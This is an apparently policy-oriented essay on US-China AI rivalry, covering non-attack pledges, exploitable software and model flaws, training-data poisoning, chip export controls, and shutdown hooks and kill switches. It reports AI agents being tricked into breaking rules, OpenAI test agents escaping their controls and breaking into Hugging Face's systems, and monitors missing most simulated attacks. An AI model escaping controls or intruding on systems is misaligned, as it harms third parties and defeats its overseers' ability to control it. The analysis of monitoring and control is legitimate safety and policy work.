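Mazarr proposes nearly the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also protect its data centres, spread them out, monitor the other's progress and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. He doesn't think the promise alone would be enough, because the two governments trust each other too little, but he sees it as a foundation for other agreements.

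India and Pakistan have kept a promise of this kind for decades. Pakistan had feared for years that India would bomb its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, and in December 1988 the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities or help anyone else to do so. The agreement came into force in 1991. Every January since 1992, each government has given the other a list of its facilities with their locations. The exchanges continued after the fighting in Kargil in 1999 and the clashes of May 2025.

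The agreement has no inspections and does not limit what either country can build. Each government reportedly suspected the other of leaving a facility off its first list. The agreement has lasted anyway, perhaps because neither country had to disarm, reveal how its plants worked or leave them undefended. Both also had their own reasons for restraint, since attacking a reactor could spread radiation across their shared border.

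A similar agreement on AI could list the largest training sites and forbid physical attacks and sabotage against them. Satellites can already find such sites, so listing them would reveal little. But an attack on a data centre, unlike one on a reactor, wouldn't contaminate the attacker's own farmland, and it might give the attacker a lead. The ban on sabotage would be hard to enforce because a failed training run might have an innocent cause. Each side would also be most tempted to break the agreement when it believed the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. India and Pakistan have never faced that temptation, because neither could hope to escape the other's nuclear weapons by finishing a reactor first.

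Mazarr answers that such a moment is unlikely to come. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, sooner in some fields than in others, and to take years to change military power. If he is right, each side would have time to catch up and would gain little from attacking. But if a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into permanent dominance, a promise would offer little protection, and Hendrycks and colleagues would have a stronger case for keeping the means to interfere.

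Better protection for data centres could make a promise not to attack them easier to keep, because an attack would achieve less. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient so that rivals have less reason to attack it. It draws on the Cold War effort to build forces that could ride out an attack, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues draw on the decision in the same period to leave cities undefended.

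Resilience also has drawbacks. Mueller warns that a government must pay for most defences in advance, and that protecting some targets may achieve little if the attacker can choose others. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a secretive race between heavily protected projects would cause panic. If the American government buried its largest data centre, it would struggle to convince Beijing that it only wanted to be safe. It might do better to start with measures that limit the damage from an attack without hiding the work, such as backup copies, spare power supplies and ordinary services spread over many sites. Mueller also lists deliberate exposure as one way Washington might reassure Beijing. A government could combine exposure with resilience by leaving its largest training site visible and within reach of attack, while making sure that its hospitals, banks and armed forces could manage without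 it.

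## Whether a known weakness stays unrepaired

A government can know for years that a rival's missiles could destroy its largest data centre and still have no cheap way to protect it. Engineers can fix most software flaws, however, once they know where to look. This makes it hard to deter a rival by threatening to exploit a flaw in its software, because a rival that knows about the flaw will probably repair it.

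### When states reveal a secret capability

In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, Green and Long (2017) use the term "clandestine capabilities" for weapons and techniques that, unlike a new tank, may stop working if the enemy understands them. For example, the United States has reportedly looked for ways to use cyber and electronic attacks to make North Korean missiles fail before launch. North Korea could fix the weaknesses if it knew what they were. The United States therefore has to choose between keeping such a technique secret, which deters nobody, and proving that it works, which may help North Korea develop a countermeasure.

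In the 1960s, the US Navy became very good at tracking the Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles, and American leaders had to decide whether to reveal this. Telling the Soviets might have made them more cautious, since they relied on those submarines for retaliation. But they could have responded by making the submarines quieter, so the United States kept its success secret. A spy ring later gave the secret away, and the Soviets found countermeasures. The United States needed years to recover even part of the advantage it had lost.

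The Soviets also changed where their submarines went, according to Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*. Early missiles had short ranges, so crews had to sail fairly close to American shores. As the missiles improved and Western navies got better at finding submarines, the Soviets kept their submarines near home, where aircraft, surface ships and shore-based missiles could protect them. At first only the Americans knew about the weakness, and the Soviets began removing it after they found out. But new submarines take years to build, so for a time Moscow knew of a weakness it could not yet repair, and a known flaw can deter during such a period.

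Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that during a long peacetime rivalry, a state is more likely to reveal a secret capability if it could replace the capability after losing it and if the rival might fail to counter it. Both conditions held in 1983, when the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about a Soviet fighter's shooting down of a Korean airliner. The Americans had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces were too inflexible to overhaul their communications quickly.

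Neither condition held for CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet control of nuclear weapons, known from East German intelligence sources. Washington kept the programme secret because it was unusual and valuable, and because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it targeted fairly easily.

A state can sometimes show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets see that stealth aircraft were effective while apparently feeding them false technical information. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. Holmes thinks governments can often find such a middle course between secrecy and disclosure. He also warns that a weapon may fail if its owner keeps it so secret that nobody can practise with it. A government that had never tried to sabotage an AI project would have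 similar reason to doubt that its sabotage plans would work.

Suppose Washington has found a flaw in the software at Horinger. If Washington knows of no others, revealing this one would probably waste it, because Beijing could then repair it. If Washington knows of ten, it can demonstrate one and let Beijing repair it, and Beijing won't know how many are left. Deterrence would then rest on Washington's reputation for finding flaws, and would be mutual only if Beijing had a similar reputation. Neither government could ever confirm that the balance still held, because neither would know how many flaws the other had in reserve.

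### How secret access can lead to war

Besides failing to deter, a hidden flaw may make competition less stable. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) examines cyberattacks on the networks that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to nuclear forces. A state can show off its missiles because an enemy who knows about them still can't stop them all, but it can't reveal that it has broken into a rival's command network, because the rival would shut it out. The state therefore knows that the rival's deterrent may not work, while the rival continues to rely on it.

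This makes war more likely because governments find it easier to settle a dispute when they agree about who would win a fight. James Fearon set out this explanation in 1995. Suppose two governments are arguing over something worth 100, and each would lose 15 by fighting, whoever won. If both think they have an even chance of winning, each expects to gain 35 from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each side more than 35.

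Now suppose the first government secretly breaks into the second's command network, which raises its chance of winning to 90%. Fighting is then worth 75 to the first government. The second doesn't know this and still wants at least 35. Their demands add up to 110, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. If the second government knew the truth, it would value fighting at −5 and would accept 25. But the first can't prove its advantage without risking it, since the second could repair the weakness and demand 35 again.

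In the nuclear crisis Gartzke and Lindsay describe, the government with secret access knows it is ahead and sees no need to back down, while its rival, unaware of its own weakness, takes risks it would otherwise avoid. Secrecy had a different effect in the rocket experiment, where players struck less often when they couldn't see each other's weapons. Neither player knew who was ahead, so any strike might have been suicidal.

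Gartzke and Lindsay work out what is likely to happen in a crisis, depending on whether there is an intrusion and what the target notices.

| What the target notices | No real intrusion | Real intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence works as usual | War is more likely, because only the attacker knows that the balance has changed |
| An intrusion it can't remove | The target may give in to a bluff, or attack while it still can | The target may give in, or attack while it still can |
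| An intrusion it thinks it has removed | A false alarm increases hostility | The old balance returns, but the target is more hostile |

Supporters of mutual vulnerability want a weakness that the target knows about and can't remove. Such a weakness might make the target more careful, but it might also lead the target to attack before it loses more. If the target can repair the weakness, any concession the attacker extracts may last only until the repair, because the target can then go back on the deal.

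Gartzke and Lindsay think the danger is greatest between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea. The strong state is better able to break in unnoticed, and the weak one may be willing to go to the brink of war. They also consider the United States and China a dangerous pair. Lindsay (2019) later stressed how hard it is to gain remote access to nuclear command networks and control them covertly, so the most alarming case may be rare.

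The same reasoning applies to secret sabotage of AI. If American hackers quietly made Chinese military models less reliable, Washington would gain an advantage in a war over Taiwan but make that war harder to prevent.

### Which AI flaws resist repair

An AI data centre runs on a lot of ordinary software, and its owner usually fixes flaws in that software soon after discovering them. Gartzke and Lindsay note that the Stuxnet worm took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and that engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of finding it. Criminals and governments pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for an unknown software flaw, which becomes almost worthless once it is public. Such flaws are useful for a surprise attack but poorly suited to maintaining a lasting balance between rivals.

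Weaknesses in the models themselves are more persistent. Researchers have known since 2013 that carefully chosen inputs can mislead neural networks, and they have found no general fix. In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences for language models. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the inventors of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. A developer can block one misleading input after seeing it, but a different one may still work.

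This nearly meets both of Green and Long's conditions. A government could demonstrate one way of misleading a rival's model, watch the rival block it, and still plausibly claim to have others. The rival could know about the weakness for years without being able to remove it.

Corrupted training data is also hard to deal with. Another study from October 2025, by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that larger models were not harder to corrupt. Roughly the same number of bad documents could plant a hidden behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), even though the larger ones learned from far more text. The researchers planted only a harmless behaviour, and today's leading models are much bigger, so the result may not extend to serious sabotage of those models. But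 an owner who discovered corrupted data might have to find the documents responsible and retrain the model, which could take months.

Corrupted data would still make an awkward deterrent. If Washington told Beijing that it had tampered with the text used to train a Chinese model, Beijing might search, find nothing, and be unable to tell whether it had missed the damage or Washington was bluffing. Beijing might retrain the model as a precaution, which would end the threat, or trust the model and discover in a crisis that the tampering was real.

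Rivals also tend to share these weaknesses. In a public contest that Zou and colleagues described in July 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to trick 22 AI agents into breaking their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, and the more capable models were not reliably harder to fool. Developers have had more than a year since then to improve their defences, so the success rates have probably changed. But American and Chinese developers build models in broadly the same way, so a weakness that comes from the method is likely to affect both.

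Exploiting the flaws that last longest may not do a rival serious harm. Misleading a model usually produces a bad answer or a wrong action, whereas a missile can destroy the building where the next model is being trained. How much damage a misled model can do depends on what its owner lets it control. An owner who can't repair the flaw can still require a person to approve important actions, or keep the model away from outside messages. *AI Security Priorities* ranks better rules for what AI agents may do third among the field's most important tasks. As owners adopt such rules, the flaw will remain but will deter less.

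### When criminals can use the same flaw

A flaw that both rivals share could encourage restraint. Neither side starts with an advantage, and a government that uses the flaw shows its rival how to use it in return. Repairing the flaw can also reveal it, because a rival that studies a software update can often work out what the update fixed.

But other people can find the flaw too. A criminal gang that disables a hospital's AI system has no training site to lose, so the threat of retaliation in kind does not deter it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in August 2026 the signatories of an industry letter predicted a growing number of increasingly complicated cyberattacks using AI. It also reported that OpenAI's models had inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. An intrusion like that could look like a rival's attack even though no government had ordered it.

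In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. They pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics and are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

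The companies told the American government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and have restricted access to the findings. Both had expected to take several years to move their own systems to the newer standards, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with the most critical systems done sooner.

Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it described two other cryptographic attacks that its Claude Mythos Preview model had helped find. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and the other improved on earlier attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system then in use, so publishing the details put nobody at immediate risk.

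A government could prove that it had broken a cipher without explaining how, just as the United States showed off stealth aircraft while hiding how they worked. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can easily verify a complete attack, like the one on a weakened version of HAWK, by checking that it recovers secret keys. Subtler improvements, like the one against AES, are much harder to check. But hiding the method wouldn't preserve the weakness for long, because a government that learns its cipher is unsafe can switch to another without knowing how the attack works. The Soviets, by contrast, couldn't easily counter stealth without understanding it.

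The two companies compete fiercely, yet neither tried to keep the weakness to use against the other. This is limited evidence about the United States and China, because the companies operate under the same government, depend on the same internet and had no wish to attack each other's systems. The separate discoveries are more informative. If two American laboratories found the weaknesses within a few months, a Chinese one might too, and the statement included a warning that "American labs are not the only research labs". A government that planned to keep such a weakness secret could not count on being the only one to know about it.

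On 2 December, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the American government's call for a faster move to the new standards. But a large technology company can replace its cryptography much faster than a small hospital or a water company with old equipment. Until the slowest organisations finish, a rival or a criminal who discovers the same mathematics could attack them. Anthropic and OpenAI give these organisations more time by withholding their methods.

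### Chips and rare earths

A country can't end its dependence on foreign suppliers in a few weeks. The United States and its allies control the supply of the most advanced AI chips, while China dominates the processing of many minerals that go into chips, magnets and weapons. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Both governments know that they depend on each other for these supplies.

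That knowledge did not stop them from hurting each other. In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its limits on chip sales, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It restricted several rare earths in April 2025 and greatly expanded those controls in October (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The pressure helped persuade Washington to back down in the wider trade war. By the time Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea that autumn, each side had felt some of the damage, and after the meeting China suspended the mineral ban and paused the October measures for a year.

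The truce has lasted, but the two governments now renew it for only a few months at a time. In November 2026 China extended its pause on the October 2025 controls until 10 January 2027. It separately extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, also into January. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November and were due to meet again in Florida in December.

Washington tightened its chip controls the same month. Its new rule took effect on 19 November and requires licences for the advanced chips in foreign data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires them for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. The Institute for Progress, a think tank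 in Washington, had estimated that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. If Washington enforces the rule strictly, China's dependence on American chips will constrain it much more.

Beijing said the rule broke the understanding between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures, but it still extended the mineral suspension. Zhao Minghao, a scholar at Fudan University, told The Straits Times that Beijing still had a "re-escalation switch" if Washington went further. Fear of retaliation may have restrained American officials as well. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary had delayed restrictions on a suspected chip smuggler to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

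This is some of the best evidence that a mutually known weakness can restrain rivals in a contest over AI. But Xi had other reasons for patience. He faces a leadership congress in 2027, and he may have taken encouragement from Trump's support for Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who favours selling advanced chips to China. A mineral ban is also much easier to reverse than the destruction of a data centre, so each government can use its leverage, see what happens and stop. That makes the standoff safer than one based on sabotage, but it also makes both sides more willing to test it.

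Meanwhile, each country is trying to escape its dependence. The Pentagon has agreed to lend $500 million to Phoenix Tailings, a company that extracts rare earths from mining waste and recycled equipment, to build a much larger plant. Tang, Funk and Ngowi (2026) report in *US faces new pressure to build weapons without China's rare earth magnets* that the plant will take 14 to 18 months to build and that most new American mines are years away. Washington has also tightened its rules against Chinese minerals in American weapons, just as war in the Middle East has increased demand for missiles.

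In 2024, China set up a third state fund for its chip industry, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips. But the forecasts for rented and smuggled chips suggest that China's factories still can't make enough chips to meet its needs. The standoff has lasted because both sides' repairs are slow, and it will weaken when either side finishes.

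### Signs that the balance is fading

Two rivals rarely remove their weaknesses at the same speed. Suppose each has one serious flaw, and each has the same chance of repairing its flaw in any given month, independently of the other. After a year, the possible results are:

| Chance of repair each month | Both still exposed | Only one still exposed | Neither exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | 20% | 1% |
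| 5% | 29% | 50% | 21% |
| 10% | 8% | 41% | 51% |

If each side has a 10% monthly chance of repairing its flaw, the rivals are five times as likely to end the year with one side exposed as with both. Relying on such flaws would probably soon leave only one side exposed, which is when a first strike is most tempting. Flaws with a 1% monthly chance of repair are much more promising. The calculation doesn't apply to a shared flaw that both sides fix with the same public update, though one side may install the update first. *AI Security Priorities* warns that cost, limited staff and the difficulty of fitting new tools into old systems can delay repairs even when a fix exists.

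It is easiest to see that one side is repairing its weaknesses faster when both publish their plans. An observer can compare the dates by which American and Chinese banks expect to change their cryptography, or track how much gallium the United States produces and how many advanced chips China makes. If one country is likely to finish years earlier, the other has a motive to use its leverage before then. Beijing's control of rare earths will give it less influence once American plants can supply the Pentagon, so the period just before they open could be tense.

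Secret hardening is much harder to spot in software than in a data centre, where construction might be visible. A government may find out only when its hackers lose access, and they may not be able to tell a deliberate defence from a routine update. Less direct signs might include a rival moving its models to networks cut off from the internet, switching suppliers without explanation, quietly stockpiling minerals, or becoming bolder in disputes where it used to be careful. None of these would prove that the rival was no longer vulnerable, and a nervous government could easily read too much into them, as McNamara did when he planned for a nationwide Soviet missile defence that did not exist.

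A rise in attacks by outsiders is a reason to expect repairs soon. If criminals start using a flaw against banks and hospitals, both governments will come under pressure to fix it, whatever they have promised each other. Suppose each rival's independent chance of repairing the flaw in any month rises from 5% to 10%. The chance that both will still be exposed a year later falls from 29% to 8%. A government that wanted to preserve the balance would have to leave its own hospitals open to attack, which would be hard to explain to the public.

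## Shutdown hooks and who can trigger them

Engineers install a shutdown hook deliberately, so two rivals could agree to keep theirs working for years, whereas a flaw is usually repaired once it is found. Whether this would make the rivals more cautious depends on who can use the hooks. The American military faced that question decades ago, when it decided whether to add a way to destroy its nuclear missiles in flight.

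### Four ways to hold the switch

An AI system's owner may be the only party able to stop it. Alternatively, the supplier of its chips or software, or a rival government, might also be able to. Under some proposals, several parties would have to act together to stop the system.

| Who can shut the system down | What this deters | Who could seize the switch | What happens in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
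| The owner alone | Nothing a rival does, though it limits accidents | A spy, a hacker or a disloyal employee | The owner may disconnect it for fear that an enemy can use it |
| The supplier | Misuse, resale or theft of the product | A hacker, or the supplier's own government | The customer may lose its systems when it most needs them |
| A rival | Whatever the rival has threatened to punish | Anyone who breaks into the rival's control centre | Each side may use its switch early, before the other disconnects it |
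| Several parties together | Breaking a rule that enough of them still support | A thief who collects enough keys | A few refusals, or even one, may block it |

In practice, a government and a company often share control over a shutdown. The US government could order an American company to stop its own system, or order an American supplier to cut off a Chinese customer. The company that carries out the order may have little say in the decision.

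### Why nobody can stop a nuclear missile after launch

If a test missile flies off course, a range safety officer can destroy it by setting off explosives attached to it. In 1986 an officer destroyed the boosters of the space shuttle Challenger this way after the shuttle broke apart. The United States has never given its operational nuclear missiles this feature. According to Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, cited in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024), Strategic Air Command refused it because it feared the Soviets would find a way to detonate the missiles in mid-flight. General Thomas Power, who led the command, warned that enemy agents could use any recall or self-destruct mechanism to "dud" the weapons.

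This was a serious objection because the right codes might have let the Soviets disarm the United States by radio, instead of having to find and destroy every silo and submarine. Even a small chance that the Soviets would get the codes could have canceled much of the benefit of hiding missiles at sea.

But the refusal left both countries exposed to their own mistakes. In 1971 they promised each other to make every effort to destroy or disarm a missile launched by accident or without permission. Frankel (1990) pointed out in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* that the United States had built nothing that could do this. He searched military and contractors' archives, spoke to former senior officials, and found no official study of the idea.

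### Frankel's answer

Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought that good codes could overcome the generals' objection. Early-warning satellites would detect an unauthorised launch, and a control centre would send a destruct code to the missile through another satellite. He calculated that the relay satellite's transmitter would need no more than 12 watts.

The code would be a random string of 32 zeros and ones, matching a string stored in the missile. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible codes. A fast computer could broadcast all of them in seconds, so Frankel's missile would receive signals only briefly and accept only a limited number of attempts. If it accepted 100, an enemy guessing at random would have about a 2 in 100 million chance of destroying it. Even if the enemy made 100 guesses at each of 1,000 missiles, the chance of destroying any of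 them would be about 1 in 43,000.

An enemy might also steal the codes. Frankel's controllers would change them regularly and encrypt each new code with another random number, known only at the missile field and the control centre. Different centres would hold the codes for different missiles, so a spy in one place could endanger only part of the force. The controllers could also split a single code between centres and require, say, any three of five pieces to rebuild it.

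None of this eliminates the danger, and Frankel quotes McGeorge Bundy's remark that "The President would want to be told that there is no risk." Frankel therefore added a second code, the "disable code", which would permanently switch off the missile's receiver. The receiver would stay active in peacetime and during a crisis, when unauthorised launches are most likely. Once leaders had irrevocably decided to launch, they could send the disable code, after which nobody could destroy the missile remotely, even with the correct destruct code.

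Frankel's argument is convincing about the risk of someone guessing the code, but less convincing about theft and faulty equipment. Allen and Levin, a retired Marine general and a technology executive, revived the idea in 2024 and argued that modern encryption makes it even safer, but they acknowledge that it assumes nobody has tampered with the missile's electronics. A spy who altered the receiver in the factory wouldn't need to guess the code, and might also block the disable code.

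A recall system could make leaders more reckless too. Frankel observed that a president who could destroy missiles in flight would have about 20 more minutes to decide whether a warning of attack was real. The president might therefore be more willing to launch on a doubtful warning, or might "play chicken" with nuclear weapons. Frankel thought this unrealistic, but a reliable off-switch could tempt an AI developer to run a system it would otherwise consider too dangerous.

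### A switch that disappears in war

Under Frankel's system, the United States and the Soviet Union would each have held the disable codes for their own missiles, so neither would have become more vulnerable to the other. Each would have benefited from the other's system because fewer accidents would have threatened it, and the codes would have left both able to retaliate.

Mutual vulnerability in AI would require shutdown hooks that a rival can trigger and the owner cannot disable. A hook restrains its owner only if the rival can still use it during a confrontation, when the owner most wants to remove it. Suppose Beijing could shut down the New Carlisle data centre, but Washington could secretly disconnect the hook. In any crisis, Beijing would have to assume that Washington had already done so.

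Making the disconnection visible creates a different problem. If Beijing sees engineers removing the hook and expects the work to take three days, it has three days to use the switch before losing it. Washington might only have wanted to protect itself, but the work would look to Beijing like preparation for a conflict.

A long notice period would help, like the six months' notice the ABM Treaty required for withdrawal. If removing a hook took six months and the rival could watch, most crises would end before the balance changed. To provide this delay, the hook would have to be part of the chips or other hardware, because an owner may be able to change software overnight.

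The rival also needs to see that a shutdown has worked. Frankel worried that a government could fake a conventional explosion and let the warhead continue. He therefore suggested destroying the warhead with a very small nuclear explosion high above the Earth, which the target country's satellites could detect. With AI, a satellite might show that a data centre had gone cold, but not whether a copy of its model was running elsewhere.

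### The kill-switch debate of 2026

Owner-held shutdown switches became a political issue in July 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their intended controls and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then changed how it shuts down its own agents, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff if an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, and it eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic for severe problems.

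This rule makes sense because an agent is easy to restart. Most alarms about rare dangers are false. A government that bombed a data centre after each one would cause a catastrophe, but a company that paused an agent would mostly lose some work.

Automatic shutdown would also let outsiders stop a harmless agent without stealing any codes, if they could make it look dangerous to the monitor. This is General Power's fear in another form. Such a shutdown would be a nuisance for an agent that answers customers' questions, but it could be disastrous for one that defends a power grid during a war.

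A shutdown switch also helps only if someone knows when to use it. Anthropic tested its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, by running 40 simulated attacks of its own design ten times each. Axios reported that the monitor never caught 20 of the attacks and caught only eight every time. Newer monitors may do better. Large AI systems also run on many computers at once, so there is often no single machine to turn off. The software company Salesforce has tried to get around this with a product that blocks the passwords and permissions an agent needs for its work.

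American politicians also wanted the government to be able to order a shutdown. On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House (Ted Lieu's office, *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). It would let the Department of Homeland Security step in when a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. Developers of AI agents would also have to build in ways to slow, suspend or stop them, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

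A law of this kind would let Washington shut down American AI systems but not Chinese ones. It could still make an agreement between the two countries easier to keep, because a government can't reliably promise to stop a project it has no authority to stop. Andrellos Mitchell, a lawyer quoted in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful*, says no government currently has the legal power to halt one of the most advanced systems once it is in use. The lack of legal power probably matters more in Washington than in Beijing, because an American company could challenge a shutdown order in court, whereas a Chinese company would find it very hard to refuse one.

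In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a similar power in an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. It would have let ministers order the shutdown of data centres, or of the AI systems in them, during an emergency. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed comparable powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*.

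The government rejected the idea on 11 September 2026, saying that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*, 2026). It argued that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed and said that superintelligences built in the United States would still "steamroll" the British (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026).

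This is a good argument against relying on a British switch for protection from foreign AI, but it doesn't address a system running out of control inside a British data centre, where a switch might at least limit the damage. The refusal also seems at odds with the government's other plans. A week earlier, ministers had been considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). In October they proposed a clause that would give them broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*).

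Most countries, like Britain, have few of the largest training sites, so a power to shut down their own would do little to restrain anyone else. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, acknowledged this in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), saying that openly distributed models make it impossible to be "an isolated island". Britain wants to discuss AI during its G20 presidency in 2027, but without an agreement it depends on American and Chinese shutdown mechanisms that it can't trigger.

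### Licences inside AI chips

A supplier can build a shutdown hook into the chips themselves. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed chips that would work only while they held a valid operating licence, a coded message that each chip would have to renew from time to time. If smugglers took a chip to a forbidden country, the issuer could refuse the next renewal and the chip would stop working.

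A licensed chip stops unless it keeps receiving codes that renew its licence, whereas a missile with Frankel's device keeps flying unless it receives a code. Cutting the chip off from outside messages therefore won't keep it running illegally for long. But an attacker could shut chips down without stealing the secret key, by blocking the renewals. An attack on the licensing office might stop chips worldwide, including those of the country that issued the licences.

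The length of the licence determines how quickly the hook works. Suppose each licence lasts 90 days and the chips' renewal dates are spread evenly. If the issuer stops renewing licences, a third of the chips will stop within 30 days and all of them within 90. With one-day licences, they would all stop within a day. Quick shutdown is better for stopping an AI system that has escaped control. Between rivals, slow shutdown may be safer, because neither could use it for a surprise attack and both would have weeks to negotiate. But the owner could also use those weeks to look for a way round the licence.

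The think tank says that versions of this technology already exist but would need strengthening against determined attempts to bypass them, Axios reported. Every country able to make advanced chips would also have to take part, since buyers could otherwise choose chips without licences. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a similar scheme, in which a regulator could stop chips remotely, and warns that it would attract hackers. Chip licences would probably rely on digital signatures, which are secure only while certain mathematical problems remain hard. Frankel's random codes don't have this weakness. The discoveries that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 show why the weakness matters. If someone broke the signature scheme, they could forge licences for smuggled chips, and the maker might be unable to replace the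 scheme in chips it had already sold.

Other suppliers may already have such a hook. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. *Building the Pause Button*, by the campaign group PauseAI, says these machines have remote kill switches, mostly in case China invades Taiwan. Using the switches would make the island's chip factories much less useful to an invader. It would not make Taiwan easier to defend, and Beijing may have reasons to invade that have nothing to do with chips.

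### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. The H20 was a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export rules. Washington had blocked its sale in April and then relented in July. The regulator said that, according to American experts, Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

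Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor giving others remote access or control, and Beijing published no technical evidence for its accusation at the time. A few days after the denial, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that chips should never have kill switches, because hackers and hostile governments would exploit them. He compared the idea to buying a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

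American politicians had made the accusation easier to believe. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which called for exported AI chips to include a way of checking their location and for a study of further security features. Bill Foster, a congressman and former physicist, wanted rules that would stop chips from starting up if they lacked the right export licence. Chinese officials could worry about what Congress might require in the H20's successors even if the H20 itself had no shutdown hook.

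Nvidia also couldn't prove that the H20 had no shutdown hook. The chip contains tens of billions of transistors, so a Chinese laboratory that found no hook could not be sure it had looked everywhere. An alleged weakness can therefore change a rival's behaviour even if it doesn't exist. But it is a poor basis for mutual restraint, because the two governments disagree about whether the weakness exists.

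Beijing may have had other motives, since the accusation gave it something to bargain with and an excuse to promote Chinese chips. In August 2025 Chinese officials reportedly discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work.

The dispute continued with later products. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200. That month Nvidia described optional software that would help owners monitor their chips, including their location. The company said the software could only read information and could not switch anything off.

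By late 2026, with its November rule on foreign data centres, Washington was putting more effort into controlling where chips are and who may rent them. Rented chips need no secret hook, because the data centre's operator can close the customer's account. *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, by the British industry group NEPIC, makes the general point that disconnecting a cloud customer is the easiest form of kill switch. A hook in equipment that the customer keeps is harder to maintain, because the supplier must be able to reach the device and the customer may disable the hook.

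If the Institute for Progress was right about how much China relies on rented chips, Chinese companies have been accepting on a large scale that foreigners can cut off their computing power, while their government warned about an off-switch in Nvidia's H20 chip.

### Whether buyers accept a hook

Buyers seem to tolerate a hook when they have no good alternative. In March 2025 some European politicians feared that Washington could remotely disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to their countries. The American office that runs the programme denied the existence of a kill switch, but the aircraft still depend on American spare parts and software updates, which Washington could withhold. Britain and Belgium nevertheless announced plans that summer to buy more, since no European manufacturer offered a comparable stealth fighter.

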